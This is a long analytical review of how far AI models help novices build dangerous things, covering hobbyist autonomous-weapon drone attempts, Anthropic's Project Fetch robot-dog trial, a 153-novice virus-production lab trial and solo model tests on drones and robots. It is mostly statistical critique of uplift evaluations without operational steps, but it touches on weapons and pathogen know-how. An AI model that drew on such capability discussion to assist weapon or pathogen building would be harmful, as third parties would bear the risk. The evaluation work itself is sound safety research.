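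The video shows that an engineer could add speech to a machine he had already built, though Gizmodo ended its story by suggesting that building autonomous killing machines at home was becoming "shockingly easy". Speech might make a finished weapon easier to use, but a novice would still need someone else to build it.

Smith's is the only one of the five cases in which a novice used a model to help build a device. Comparing his failure with Burke's success can't show that expertise explains the difference, because their tasks also differed. Burke wrote software for a drone that could already fly, and *Project Pilot* used a drone that had been bought. Smith tried to assemble the aircraft, program it and make it hunt. In none of the five cases did an expert attempt Smith's task or a novice attempt Burke's.

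### Where the novices got stuck

The cases are more useful for showing how a project unfolds. When Burke's program failed, it often produced an error message. He copied the message into the chat and asked the model to fix the fault, without reading the code to find it himself. A person could do this without understanding the message. A misplaced wire produces no message, so the builder has to notice the problem, work out which part of the machine to suspect and describe it, and someone with those skills would need a chatbot much less.

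This may explain Smith's experience better than a division between software and hardware, because software can also go wrong without an error message. Lynch thought his finished application read documents on his own computer, but it was sending them to Google's Gemini model for analysis, which could be a serious security breach with military papers. The application appeared to work, so he had no reason to ask about it. He also noticed that the chatbots made mistakes on subjects he knew well. They presumably made mistakes on other subjects too, where he would have had trouble catching them.

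Smith's last flight went wrong in a similar way. The drone followed its instructions but lacked context that a person would have taken for granted, and he learned this only when it crashed. A trial should therefore have someone other than the novice check whether the result works, using a test fixed in advance. If researchers had just asked Lynch whether his application was finished, they would have missed the fault.

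Smith still had trouble judging advice when he hired people. He had to get past a few people he calls "obvious hustlers" before he found useful help, and he then paid one expert to explain another's answers. A model could help with that by putting an expert's answer in simpler terms. But a novice who cannot tell good instructions from bad ones will have the same trouble whether the instructions come from a chatbot, a tutorial or a paid consultant.

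The contrast between one day of programming and months of assembly also suggests a limit on how much time a model can save. Suppose, with invented figures, that assembly takes 150 days with or without a model, and that a model cuts programming from 60 days to one. The whole project then shrinks from 210 days to 151, or by only 28%. If the machine fails because of the assembly, the faster programming has not raised the builder's chance of success.

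Saving time on one step could still matter if that step is where people give up. Smith writes that after months of toil, the sudden progress with the software was "thrilling". A quick success during a frustrating project might persuade someone to carry on. Researchers would miss this effect if they recorded only the final result, but they could detect it by also logging when participants stop work and what they were doing just before.

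### One attempt is not a success rate

Burke's flight showed that models available in 2025 could write a working control station when an expert directed them, and later failures don't change that. Smith's crash is less conclusive, because it shows only that one man failed with the tools and helpers he had. Another novice might have succeeded the following week.

Even if Smith had been chosen at random from all novices with chatbots, we could learn almost nothing about their success rate from his result. At the usual 95% confidence level, one failure in one attempt is compatible with any true rate from zero up to 95%, and one success would have been compatible with any rate from 5% to 100%. The other four cases do not help, because they involve different tasks and mostly different kinds of people.

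The cases also became public for different reasons. News of the rifle spread because it was spectacular. Smith had planned his film before he knew how the project would end, and he published the failure in detail, so his account is less prone to survivorship bias than most of the hobby record. A set of such attempts, all announced in advance and reported whatever the result, could begin to give a success rate. But a reporter looking for a story about dangerous AI is an unusual novice, with a budget for hired help and a reason to persist that most people would not have.

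Negative results also go out of date quickly. Burke abandoned his project because of a limit that a new model removed, and Fable 5 failed with the real drone at most months before another company's model passed Andon Labs' test. Lynch worked mostly by chatting in a web browser, but MIT Lincoln Laboratory notes that tools built into a programming environment are now standard. A cadet starting today might get much further with the software. It is less certain that newer models would have saved Smith's drone, because most of his trouble was with the assembly, which better code would not have fixed.

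The cases give the least evidence about what each builder would have done without the model. Smith might have found a tested tutorial, built a simpler drone and got it flying within weeks, in which case the chatbots held him back. He might also have hired experts from the start. Or he might have given up when the first kit failed to arrive, in which case the chatbots helped him a lot, though not enough to produce a working weapon. His account is consistent with all three possibilities. The models may even have mainly affected his decision to try, since his belief that they had made such weapons easy to build was part of the reason for the film.

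The experts he hired make the comparison harder still, because if the drone had worked, nobody could have said how much of the success was due to them and how much to the chatbots. A trial can deal with this by giving everyone the same access to human help, or none, and varying only the model. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) made a small comparison of this kind with eight of the company's researchers.

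## A controlled trial with a robot dog

Project Fetch took place in a warehouse in August 2025, and Anthropic published the results that November. Eight of the company's researchers and engineers took part. None was a roboticist, and the closest experience Anthropic mentions is high school Lego robotics. The organisers randomly divided them into two teams of four and gave each team a commercial four-legged robot, internet access and one day. Only one team could use Claude Opus 4.1, then the company's leading model.

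Each team had to make its robot dog bring a beach ball back to a patch of artificial grass, in three increasingly difficult phases. In the first phase, they steered the robot with the manufacturer's controller to get a feel for it. In the second, they connected their own computers to the robot and its sensors and wrote a program to steer it instead. In the third, they had to write software for the robot to find and fetch the ball with nobody steering.

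Anthropic wanted a task that would fill the day but that some participants could do, since a task that nobody can do would show no uplift. That makes sense for detecting a difference, but it also makes the size of the difference a poor guide to tasks that are much easier or much harder.

### Seven tasks against six

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it completed six.

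| Task | Team with Claude | Team without Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the ball with the manufacturer's controller | Completed | Completed |
| Connect to the camera | Completed, faster | Completed after a hint |
| Connect to the lidar, a laser sensor that maps the surroundings | Completed, faster | Completed near the end of the day |
| Write a program to steer the robot | Completed | Completed, faster |
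| Fetch the ball using that program | Completed | Completed |
| Track the robot's position | Completed | Completed, faster |
| Detect the ball | Completed | Not completed |
| Fetch the ball autonomously | Not completed | Not completed |

The observed uplift depends on how success is defined. It is zero if success means autonomous fetching within the day, because both teams failed, and 100 percentage points if success means software that detects the ball, because the one team with Claude succeeded and the one team without it did not. The task count of seven against six doesn't resolve this either, because the tasks depend on each other, and a team that cannot connect to its robot cannot do any of the later ones.

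The teams differed more clearly in speed. Anthropic reported that on the four programming tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other took 361. Working faster can make success more likely when people face a deadline or run out of patience, but speed alone doesn't measure the chance of success.

### Where the three hours went

The team without Claude was faster at two of those four tasks, writing the steering program and tracking the robot's position. Its lag on the two connection tasks must therefore have been slightly larger than the overall three-hour gap.

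There were several ways to connect to the robot, and some of the online information about them was wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim and gave up on the easiest method too early. It still had no connection by lunch, so the organisers eventually gave it a hint, which almost certainly made the measured gap between the teams smaller. Without the hint, the team might have finished only the first task. But the gap also depends heavily on one mistake by one team, and another four people without Claude might have tried the easy method first.

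The lidar figure has a different problem, because it may not account for how many people worked on the task. Once the team without Claude had a picture from the camera, one member kept working on the lidar while the others moved on. If the organisers timed each task from start to finish, an afternoon's work by one person counted the same as an afternoon's work by all four, and the gap in hours of labour could be smaller than the gap in elapsed time.

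Before the event, Anthropic checked whether Opus 4.1 could do the tasks alone. It could not, and it also got stuck at connecting. This gives a rough version of the three-way comparison that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. People alone needed a hint and the model alone failed, but people with the model connected without much trouble, so those people were probably doing more than relaying the model's answers. With only about one attempt in each condition, this is only suggestive, but it is more informative about how a model helps than the overall ratio of two to one.

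The times for the other two tasks don't reflect some differences in quality. The steering program written with Claude took longer to write, but it showed the operator live video, while the other team had to steer by occasional still images. On position tracking, the team with Claude had nearly solved the problem by the time the other team finished, but its plot was flipped. It then tried a colleague's quite different approach, made no progress, and returned to correct the first one.

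The team with Claude wrote 10,309 lines of code against the other team's 1,136, about nine times as many, but some of them were for side projects, such as a controller that took commands in conversational English, so code volume is a poor measure of uplift. Members of both teams also guessed that the team without Claude would do better in a quiz on the robot's software library. If they were right, the team with Claude saved time but learned less about the library. That is probably not a serious problem for professional programmers, but it may be for a novice who later has to work out why a machine has stopped.

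### One team on each side

Anthropic concludes that the experiment "demonstrated substantial AI uplift in robotics", while acknowledging that it had only two teams. The small number is a more serious problem than it may sound. The observed difference between the teams, D, has two parts:

D = τ + (u₁ − u₀)

Here τ is the effect of Claude, and u₁ and u₀ are everything else that made each team fast or slow, such as its members' talents, how well they got on and which web page they happened to read first. Calculating a standard error for D requires an estimate of how much teams with the same tools vary. That takes at least two teams with the same tools, but Project Fetch had one team with Claude and one without.

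This design is well known in medical research. *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* calls it an individually randomized group treatment trial, in which researchers randomly assign individuals, who then receive the treatment as a group. Kahan and Morris (2013), in *Assessing potential sources of clustering in individually randomised trials*, show that an analysis must account for the groups if members' outcomes are correlated and members of a group tend to get the same treatment. In Project Fetch, outcomes within a team were perfectly correlated because its four members shared one robot and one result. *Accounting for Context in Randomized Trials after Assignment* finds that if a trial puts everyone receiving the treatment into a single group, researchers cannot test the difference between treatment and control against its standard error.

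More participants per team would not have helped. *Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design* (Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues, 2023) criticised a depression study that tested each of two treatments at a single hospital, with 41 patients per hospital. The test's degrees of freedom equalled the number of hospitals minus two, which was zero. The paper called for the study to be relabelled a quasi-experiment. *Impact of resistance training intensity on body composition and nutritional intake* (Keller, Deemer and colleagues, 2025) made the same objection to an exercise trial with one campus per programme, and stated that no suitable method exists for analysing such data.

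Project Fetch is somewhat better than those two studies, which compared groups that already existed. Anthropic assigned individuals at random, so if it could repeat the day many times with new random teams, the differences between people would average out and leave the effect of Claude on teams like these. But it ran the day only once. If Claude made no difference and one of the two teams was always going to be twice as fast, there would still have been a 50% chance that the faster team was the one with Claude.

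The size of the gap adds some information when combined with an estimate of how much programmers vary. *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* (Prechelt, 1999) collected work times from 61 software experiments and found that a typical programmer in the slower half takes about twice as long as one in the faster half. *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions* (Jørgensen) found a similar ratio, 2.44, for average productivity. It also found that a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve, fits such data well.

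With a lognormal distribution and Prechelt's ratio, two programmers picked at random would differ in speed by a factor of two or more about 34% of the time. Teams should vary less, because fast and slow members partly cancel out. If a team's speed were the average of four independent members' speeds (on the logarithmic scale), two equally equipped teams would differ that much only about 6% of the time. But one bad decision can hold up a whole team for a morning when its members share one robot, so a team may vary almost as much as a single person. The chance of a twofold gap without any help from Claude could thus be anywhere from about 6% to about 34%, and the trial has no data to narrow the range.

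Shared bad luck of this kind affected a team in *Plat_Forms*, a 2007 programming contest in which nine teams of three professionals built the same website, three teams each using Java, Perl and PHP. One Java team lost almost a day to setting up its server. Another Java team produced the most complete site, so the evaluators could tell that Java was not the cause. With only one team per language, they might have concluded that Java was slow.

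Romero-Severson and colleagues think that uplift studies should describe in detail how people work with the model instead of testing hypotheses. Project Fetch did well by that standard. It found that the difficulty was in connecting to the robot, and it gave a believable reason why a model would help, which is that it can sort good information from bad. The study is best read as a case study. But a government that wants to know how many more people would succeed still needs a number, and readers will repeat the figure "about half the time".

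### A p-value from two conversations

Anthropic recorded what the participants said, and Claude wrote a program that counted words expressing positive emotion, negative emotion and confusion. The team without Claude used more negative words (p = 0.0017), the only difference that Anthropic reports as statistically significant. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment has no effect.) That team also expressed confusion twice as often and asked 44% more questions than the team with Claude.

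The p-value of 0.0017 cannot come from comparing eight people. The test was a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the values and measures how unevenly the ranks are split between the groups. Krzywinski and Altman (2014) explain in *Nonparametric tests* that small samples allow only a few arrangements of ranks, which limits how small the p-value can be. Two groups of four can be arranged in 70 ways, and only two of those separate the groups completely, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. A p-value of 0.0017 requires at least 13 values. Anthropic does not say what the values were, but they presumably came from stretches of conversation.

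Stretches of one team's conversation are not independent, because a team's mood tends to persist and one member's complaint sets off another's. The test therefore supports the claim that these two conversations differed in tone, but not that taking Claude away generally makes teams unhappy. Even between these two teams, the difference in net emotion (positive words minus negative ones) was not significant (p = 0.27), because the team without Claude cheered up when things began to work and the team with Claude was disappointed at the end.

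A near-collision was another, more immediate reason for low spirits. The team with Claude told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, forgetting that the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser caught the robot in time.

### Programmers without their usual tool

Every participant used Claude daily at work. Members of the team without it said that working without it felt strange, and some said their coding skills seemed less sharp than before. The trial therefore compared people who had their normal tools with people who had just lost one, whereas uplift usually means the benefit to people who gain one. Anthropic expects a smaller gap between teams less familiar with AI, because those given it would need time to learn to use it and those without it would not miss it.

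Their programming skill may have had the opposite effect, making the measured benefit smaller than it would be for novices. All eight could read and write code unaided, which is how the team without Claude finished two tasks first. Someone who can't program might have finished none of the programming tasks without a model. It is unclear which effect is larger, so the result can't be treated as an upper or lower limit on the benefit to novices.

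The teams also shared a room, which may have affected the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, warns that participants who work side by side may pass on information, and that search engines with built-in AI can expose a control group to AI it is supposed to work without. Either would make the measured gap between the teams too small. Anthropic reports no sign that information passed between the teams, but the team without Claude did use the internet.

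### From the robot dog to a home-built device

Parts of the task resemble building automated aiming and firing hardware. The participants had to get unfamiliar equipment working from unreliable documentation, then write software that sensed something and moved a machine towards it. Mistakes had physical effects, as with the runaway robot. The team with Claude also trained its software to recognise its green ball. This worked in testing until someone put the ball on the green artificial grass.

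By the end of the day, this team's robot could find the ball, walk to it and knock it about, but could not bring it back. That failure is not very reassuring, because a machine meant to strike something does not have to bring it back. It is also a poor guide to what is possible now. A colleague with more robotics experience later completed the task, and by June 2026 a newer Claude could do everything except the last step on its own.

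The task was harmless, so Claude had no reason to refuse. The trial therefore measured what a model can contribute when it doesn't refuse, whereas someone building a weapon may have to find another model or give up. One day is also too short to show who would persist for months, as Smith did with his drone.

The largest difference is that nobody in Project Fetch built anything. The robot came from a factory in working order, so when a computer failed to connect to it, the fault was almost certainly in the software or the way the team was using it. When Smith's drone malfunctioned, the cause could have been the code, a damaged part or any of a dozen wires, and he had to narrow it down by looking at and handling the machine. Project Fetch did not test whether a model helps with this kind of diagnosis.

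## What biology trials show about novices and hands-on work

Biologists have done more than engineers to test whether a chatbot helps beginners find faults in something they have made. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, half of them with the best models then available. Each novice worked alone and got a separate result, so the trial avoids Project Fetch's problem of having only one team in each group.

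### Why biology came first

An engineered disease could kill far more people than a home-built gun turret, and AI companies and governments have treated it as one of the most pressing risks to study. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that governments can limit nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material, but dangerous organisms occur in nature and the equipment for working with them is common. The difficulty of laboratory work is therefore one of the main barriers, and a model might make that work easier.

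Biologists also have good proxy tasks, because a person can practise many of the same techniques on harmless material. They needed trials because companies could no longer use written tests to argue that a model was safe on the grounds that it knew less than an expert. By early 2025, according to METR, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

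The earliest trials tested only planning. Gupta and colleagues describe a RAND trial in which 15 teams planned biological attacks with or without the language models available in summer 2023. The plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). Large trials are no longer limited to biology. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomized hacking trial with 157 participants that ended in January 2026, but there has been no hardware trial on that scale.

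### 153 novices, eight weeks

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the laboratory trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) defined novices as adults with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological science, so they knew more than the average person. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen for banned content.

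The team blocked chatbots on the control group's devices and network. Only four of the 76 later reported using AI, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Everyone had four hours of chatbot training before learning which group they were in.

Participants faced five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a low-risk virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions. They could try each task as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions. The scientists who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them. Before the trial began, the team registered its main measure, the share of participants who completed all three core tasks, so it could not pick a more favorable one afterwards.

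The table combines the paper's figures with those in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary.

| Task | Internet alone | With models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small amounts of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | +4 points |
| Growing cells (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.5 points |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | −2 points |
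| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% | +6 points |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% | +3 points |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

Five people finished the core tasks without models and four did with models. The difference was far from statistically significant (P = 0.759).

The result for growing cells came closest to statistical significance, with P = 0.059. But the team tested four single tasks this way, and if models had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one result would be this favourable about 22% of the time. The difference was larger among participants who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%, P = 0.025). That comparison is less reliable, because people who dropped out of one group may have differed from those who dropped out of the other.

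People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier and in fewer attempts. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into smaller steps, the group with models was ahead at 21 of 22. (The figure in Active Site's summary is 16 of 17.) These results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a lead gained at the start of a task can carry through several steps. The pattern suggests that models helped people get started, which fits Smith's sudden progress with his drone's software.

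### How much the trial can rule out

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to the chatbots multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62.

If 25% of novices could complete a task unaided, the interval would allow a success rate with a chatbot anywhere from about 19%, which would mean the chatbot hindered them, to about 66%. The interval includes the possibility of no effect, although the analysis puts the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. It excludes the fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example. But the researchers turned to this analysis only after finding how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less trust than the measure they had registered.

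For the three core tasks together, the observed ratio was 0.79, with an interval of 0.24 to 2.62. (The shared upper limit is a coincidence.) Four of 77 novices succeeded with models and five of 76 without, which gives an approximate 95% interval for the difference from 10 percentage points worse with models to 7 points better. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with models and 12% without, a gain of 15 points. The trial is good evidence against an effect that large for novices like these using mid-2025 models.

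The trial is much weaker evidence against a smaller effect. If models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference only about 36% of the time. That increase would still mean more than 50 extra successes per 1,000 attempts, which could matter a great deal for a weapon.

Participants also performed unevenly, which the average doesn't show. Only people who had succeeded at growing cells could attempt virus production. If success at virus production had been unrelated to success at assembling DNA, about two people in each group would have completed all three core tasks, but four did in one group and five in the other. The counts are small, but they suggest that a few novices were good at most tasks. Those novices are a better guide to what a capable attacker could do than the average participant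 is.

Even a large uplift would not translate directly into harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak, presumably because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

### Larger gains on a computer

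Studies in which participants produce answers or plans have found bigger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had backgrounds in fields such as English and philosophy and alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did a single task, either with or without models.

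In the headline result, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, but the interval given, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the chance of one. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The assisted novices beat experts on three of the four test sets with expert scores. Nearly 90% of these novices gave no sign that the models' safeguards had caused them difficulty.

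One exception was a long virology problem, on which people without models scored 0.582 and people with them scored 0.534. The researchers had given participants the key scientific paper, so the models may have lost much of their value, which could lie in finding the right information. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

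The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute found that non-experts had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan when they used a model, with an interval of 2.8 to 7.9. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored 2.53 times as high when written with Claude Opus 4 as when written with the internet alone. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials contributed to its decision to place that model under stricter safeguards, and earlier studies had samples as small as eight to ten people. A ratio of scores differs from a ratio of success rates, because a plan can earn most of the marks and still omit an essential step.

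Planning trials do not always show a gain either. Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material gain for radiological attacks but not for biological, chemical or nuclear ones.

The contrast between a fourfold gain on a computer and almost none in the laboratory is partly an effect of using ratios. Zhang and colleagues' novices gained about 12 percentage points on computer-based tasks. People growing cells in the laboratory gained a similar 13.5 points, but they started at 55%, so their success rate rose by only a quarter. There is still a real gap, because the computer-based gain is more than twice as large in odds, and the other laboratory tasks showed much smaller differences on any scale.

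### Hands-on skill or bad advice

The obvious explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, which makes sense if watching someone do a procedure teaches things that text does not. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to models lost confidence in them, while those without access became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped.

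Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, used chat records to examine how the group with models had handled the DNA task. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right materials from a list and the right way to combine them, a step that requires only a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing the right materials, but many of them had ordered several options and then used the wrong ones.

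| Stage of the DNA task (group with models) | People |
|---|---|
| In the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people had a workable plan, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Dividing the same 12 successes by the 56 people in the original analysis gives 21%, which makes the hands-on work seem much harder. The models had often given wrong advice about the materials.

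If all 60 people who requested materials had received perfect advice and then done as well as those 29, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have succeeded, compared with 18% of the people without models. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the people who got the plan right may also have been better with their hands. Still, one bad answer, given before anyone touched the equipment, could have hidden a substantial uplift. Practical skill also seems to matter a lot, since more than half of the people with a workable plan failed.

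*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that inexperience offers little protection against misuse, because the simplest route needs only basic laboratory skills. The cell-growing results partly support this. Experts had expected beginners to find that task hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half managed it with only the internet. But the low success rates elsewhere suggest that practical skill still matters.

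### People who could not get the best from the model

Novices also fail to get the answers a model can give. On two of the test sets in Zhang and colleagues' study, the best model working alone scored 0.492 and 0.605, while novices using models scored 0.253 and 0.422. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) found an even wider gap: models given medical cases identified relevant conditions 94.9% of the time, but members of the public using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people without them. That study involved no hands-on work, so the loss must have come from the conversations between people and models.

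In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph might have shown a fault they could not describe. Neither uploading more images nor using the models more predicted success at growing cells. But AISI reports that in its internal laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model succeeded more often. Neither pattern settles whether heavier use helps. Heavy use can look useless because people who are stuck ask more questions, or effective because keen people both ask more and work harder. To separate these effects, researchers would have to randomly assign some participants to extra training or encouragement.

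The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training could gain more from language models than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed the benefit, but they could test this only on the cell-growing task and had excluded anyone with much experience.

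### When almost everyone fails

So few people finished that the laboratory trial also had a floor effect. When nearly everyone fails a task, researchers cannot distinguish someone who almost finished from someone who never started. The team had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to finish, nearly three times the actual rate.

In a small Los Alamos study, Romero-Severson and colleagues gave ten employees a three-day laboratory procedure. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five could use only the internet. Three of the five with ChatGPT completed the procedure on the first attempt, against one of the five without. Within two attempts, four with ChatGPT and three without had completed it. A chemical test confirmed the intended product for three people with ChatGPT and two without. If ChatGPT had no effect, a first-attempt result at least this favourable to the ChatGPT group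 would happen about 26% of the time. Experts helped people who were stuck, so the success rates do not show what novices can do alone.

They argue for dividing a procedure into segments that each participant can attempt even after failing the previous one, and for recording mistakes as well as success in each. People who fail early usually provide no data on the later steps. Separate segments let researchers collect data from every participant on every step and see where a model helps. For a device, this could mean giving a participant who failed at assembly a working machine before the programming stage.

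If a model helps novices with nine steps out of ten but everyone fails at the tenth, they build no more working devices than they would without it. Intermediate scores can show what might happen once a better model or a friend with the right skill removes that obstacle, but the measure that matters for safety is still whether the finished device works.

### No laboratory trial of 2026 models yet

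The models in these studies are old by the field's standards. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly worded questions much better. The researchers expect future trials to find greater uplift. This seems likely for the DNA task, where the models' errors did so much harm, but better answers alone don't show that more beginners would succeed.

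No published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with 2026 models. The closest study is a planning exercise in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), in which a small group of novices used Reflection's Beam model or its competitor Kimi K3 to write plans for reconstructing a virus. Beam helped less than Kimi K3, according to the graders' scores. The exercise compared only the two models, so it did not measure uplift over the internet alone, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says it is at an early stage of running laboratory trials for more capable models. Active Site intends to repeat its study.

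The delay has mostly practical causes. METR's author estimates that the 153-person trial cost $1.9 million and says it took four people more than a year of focused work. He thinks finding people who can run such studies is a bigger obstacle than the money, and he recommends a new trial about every six months. Once researchers have recruited the participants, testing another model adds little to the cost.

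### From the laboratory to the workshop

There are good reasons to expect chatbots to help more with hardware than they did with biology. More of the work is software, which a coding agent can write and test without depending on the user's manual skill. Feedback is also faster and cheaper. A beginner growing cells may wait days to learn that something went wrong, while someone building a machine can see immediately that it does not move and try again the same afternoon.

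Faster feedback also helps people without a model, though, so it does not necessarily mean greater uplift. As an invented example, suppose that a model raises the chance that each attempt works from 5% to 10%, and that attempts are independent.

| Attempts a person can make | Succeed without a model | Succeed with a model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 27% | 13 points |
| 10 | 40% | 65% | 25 points |
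| 50 | 92% | 99% | 7 points |

Uplift grows at first as people get more attempts, then shrinks once most of them would succeed without the model. Attempts are not independent, because a beginner who misunderstands a fault can make the same mistake fifty times. Each new attempt would be more useful if the model suggested a different cause, but would be wasted if it kept suggesting the wrong part. Some failures also break the machine, as Smith found, so a beginner cannot always try again right away.

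The evidence about advice on physical equipment is less encouraging. In preparatory work for the Los Alamos study, a version of ChatGPT with visual and audio input often gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on devices that had no red button. The researchers largely solved this by switching to o1, but those devices were standard laboratory equipment with published instructions. A home-built machine may be the only one of its kind, so the model depends on what the builder notices and reports, which was the problem with Smith's wiring.

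Photographs may reduce this difficulty. AISI found that in mid-2025 models began to outperform experts at troubleshooting laboratory problems from images and text. But in those tests the examiners had chosen what to show. A novice with a faulty machine has to decide what to photograph, and some faults appear only while the machine is moving.

Biology's split between computer work and handwork does not neatly match the split between software and assembly either. The most serious errors in the DNA task came in a step that needed only a computer, and participants did not learn of them until much later. As with Smith's wiring and Lynch's application, there was no sign of the mistake when it happened, and that may matter more than whether the step is physical.

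For these reasons, the biology figures should not be used to estimate uplift in hardware. Applying the 1.42-fold result to a home-built device assumes the same mix of tasks, the same unaided success rate and the same quality of advice, none of which is likely. A larger uplift is plausible where the obstacle is programming, but much less certain where it is assembly. Expert opinion cannot reliably replace testing here, because the specialists behind the laboratory trial overestimated how many beginners would finish and underestimated how many could grow cells.

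## Tests of models working alone on robots, drones and guidance software

New models came out before the biologists could finish their laboratory trial. A solo test, in which a model does the whole task with no novice involved, is much quicker. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) report in *Inspect Robots* that once they had set up a test on real robot arms, each additional model took only three to eight hours. Researchers can test new models this way soon after release, and in 2026 several groups did so with robots, drones and simulated weapons. The models improved quickly, but mostly at software, which is only part of what a novice needs to build a working device.

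### The robot dog without a team

In June 2026 Anthropic repeated most of Project Fetch with Claude Opus 4.7 in place of a human team. A researcher only plugged a laptop into the robot dog, gave the model its opening instructions, approved its commands and told it when to start the next task. The table compares the model's average times over three attempts with those of the two teams from August 2025.

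| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four programming tasks that both teams completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| The same four, plus detecting the ball | Not completed | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |
| Fetching the ball autonomously | Not completed | Not completed | Not completed |

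Opus 4.7 was about 19 times as fast as the team with Claude, partly because it quickly found a good way to connect to the robot's sensors. That step had held up both Opus 4.1 and the team without Claude. Anthropic says it made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics and attributes the gain to general progress. If that is right, a company cannot keep this ability out of its models just by not training them on robots.

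Speed is again only an indirect measure of success. Opus 4.7 completed all five programming tasks in all three attempts, but with so few attempts its true success rate could be as low as 37% at the 95% confidence level.

The model still failed to fetch the ball. It could walk the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but could not control it well enough to bring it back. People steering by hand had managed this after some practice, because they could see the ball drift and correct the next push. Anthropic notes that a person at the controls may still do better than the model on some tasks.

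The five tasks that Opus 4.7 completed are fairly direct evidence about novices, because almost anyone could have done the researcher's part. A person who cannot program could probably get the same results with the same model and robot. This applies only to a ready-made robot, and Anthropic says more research is needed on whether models can help design robots or adapt them to particular jobs.

### Finding and following a person indoors

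The drone project by Anthropic and Andon Labs was a harder test. The job was to find a person and follow them through an office. Andon Labs divided it into five sub-tasks: mapping the office from video, working out where the drone is on the map, flying between rooms, recognising the person from a reference photo, and following them. It then built a benchmark, Drone-Bench, that reproduces each sub-task in software, so that it could test models repeatedly without flying a drone.

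Andon Labs' staff worked with coding agents to write a program for each sub-task, and a model passes if its own program does at least as well. Andon Labs calls this standard the baseline, but it shows what AI experts achieve with models. The baseline used to calculate uplift is what novices achieve without them. A model that reaches Andon Labs' standard is probably far better at this kind of software than an unaided novice, but the benchmark does not measure how much better.

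Andon Labs tested 15 models from three developers, from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models tended to get further on every sub-task. Fable 5 did best, passing four of the five in at least one of ten simulated runs. It never passed mapping, where the best score was about 47% of the baseline. On average across the ten runs, it reached the baseline on three sub-tasks. Average performance trailed the best runs by about six months, so Fable 5's typical run in mid-2026 matched the best runs of earlier models at the start of the year.

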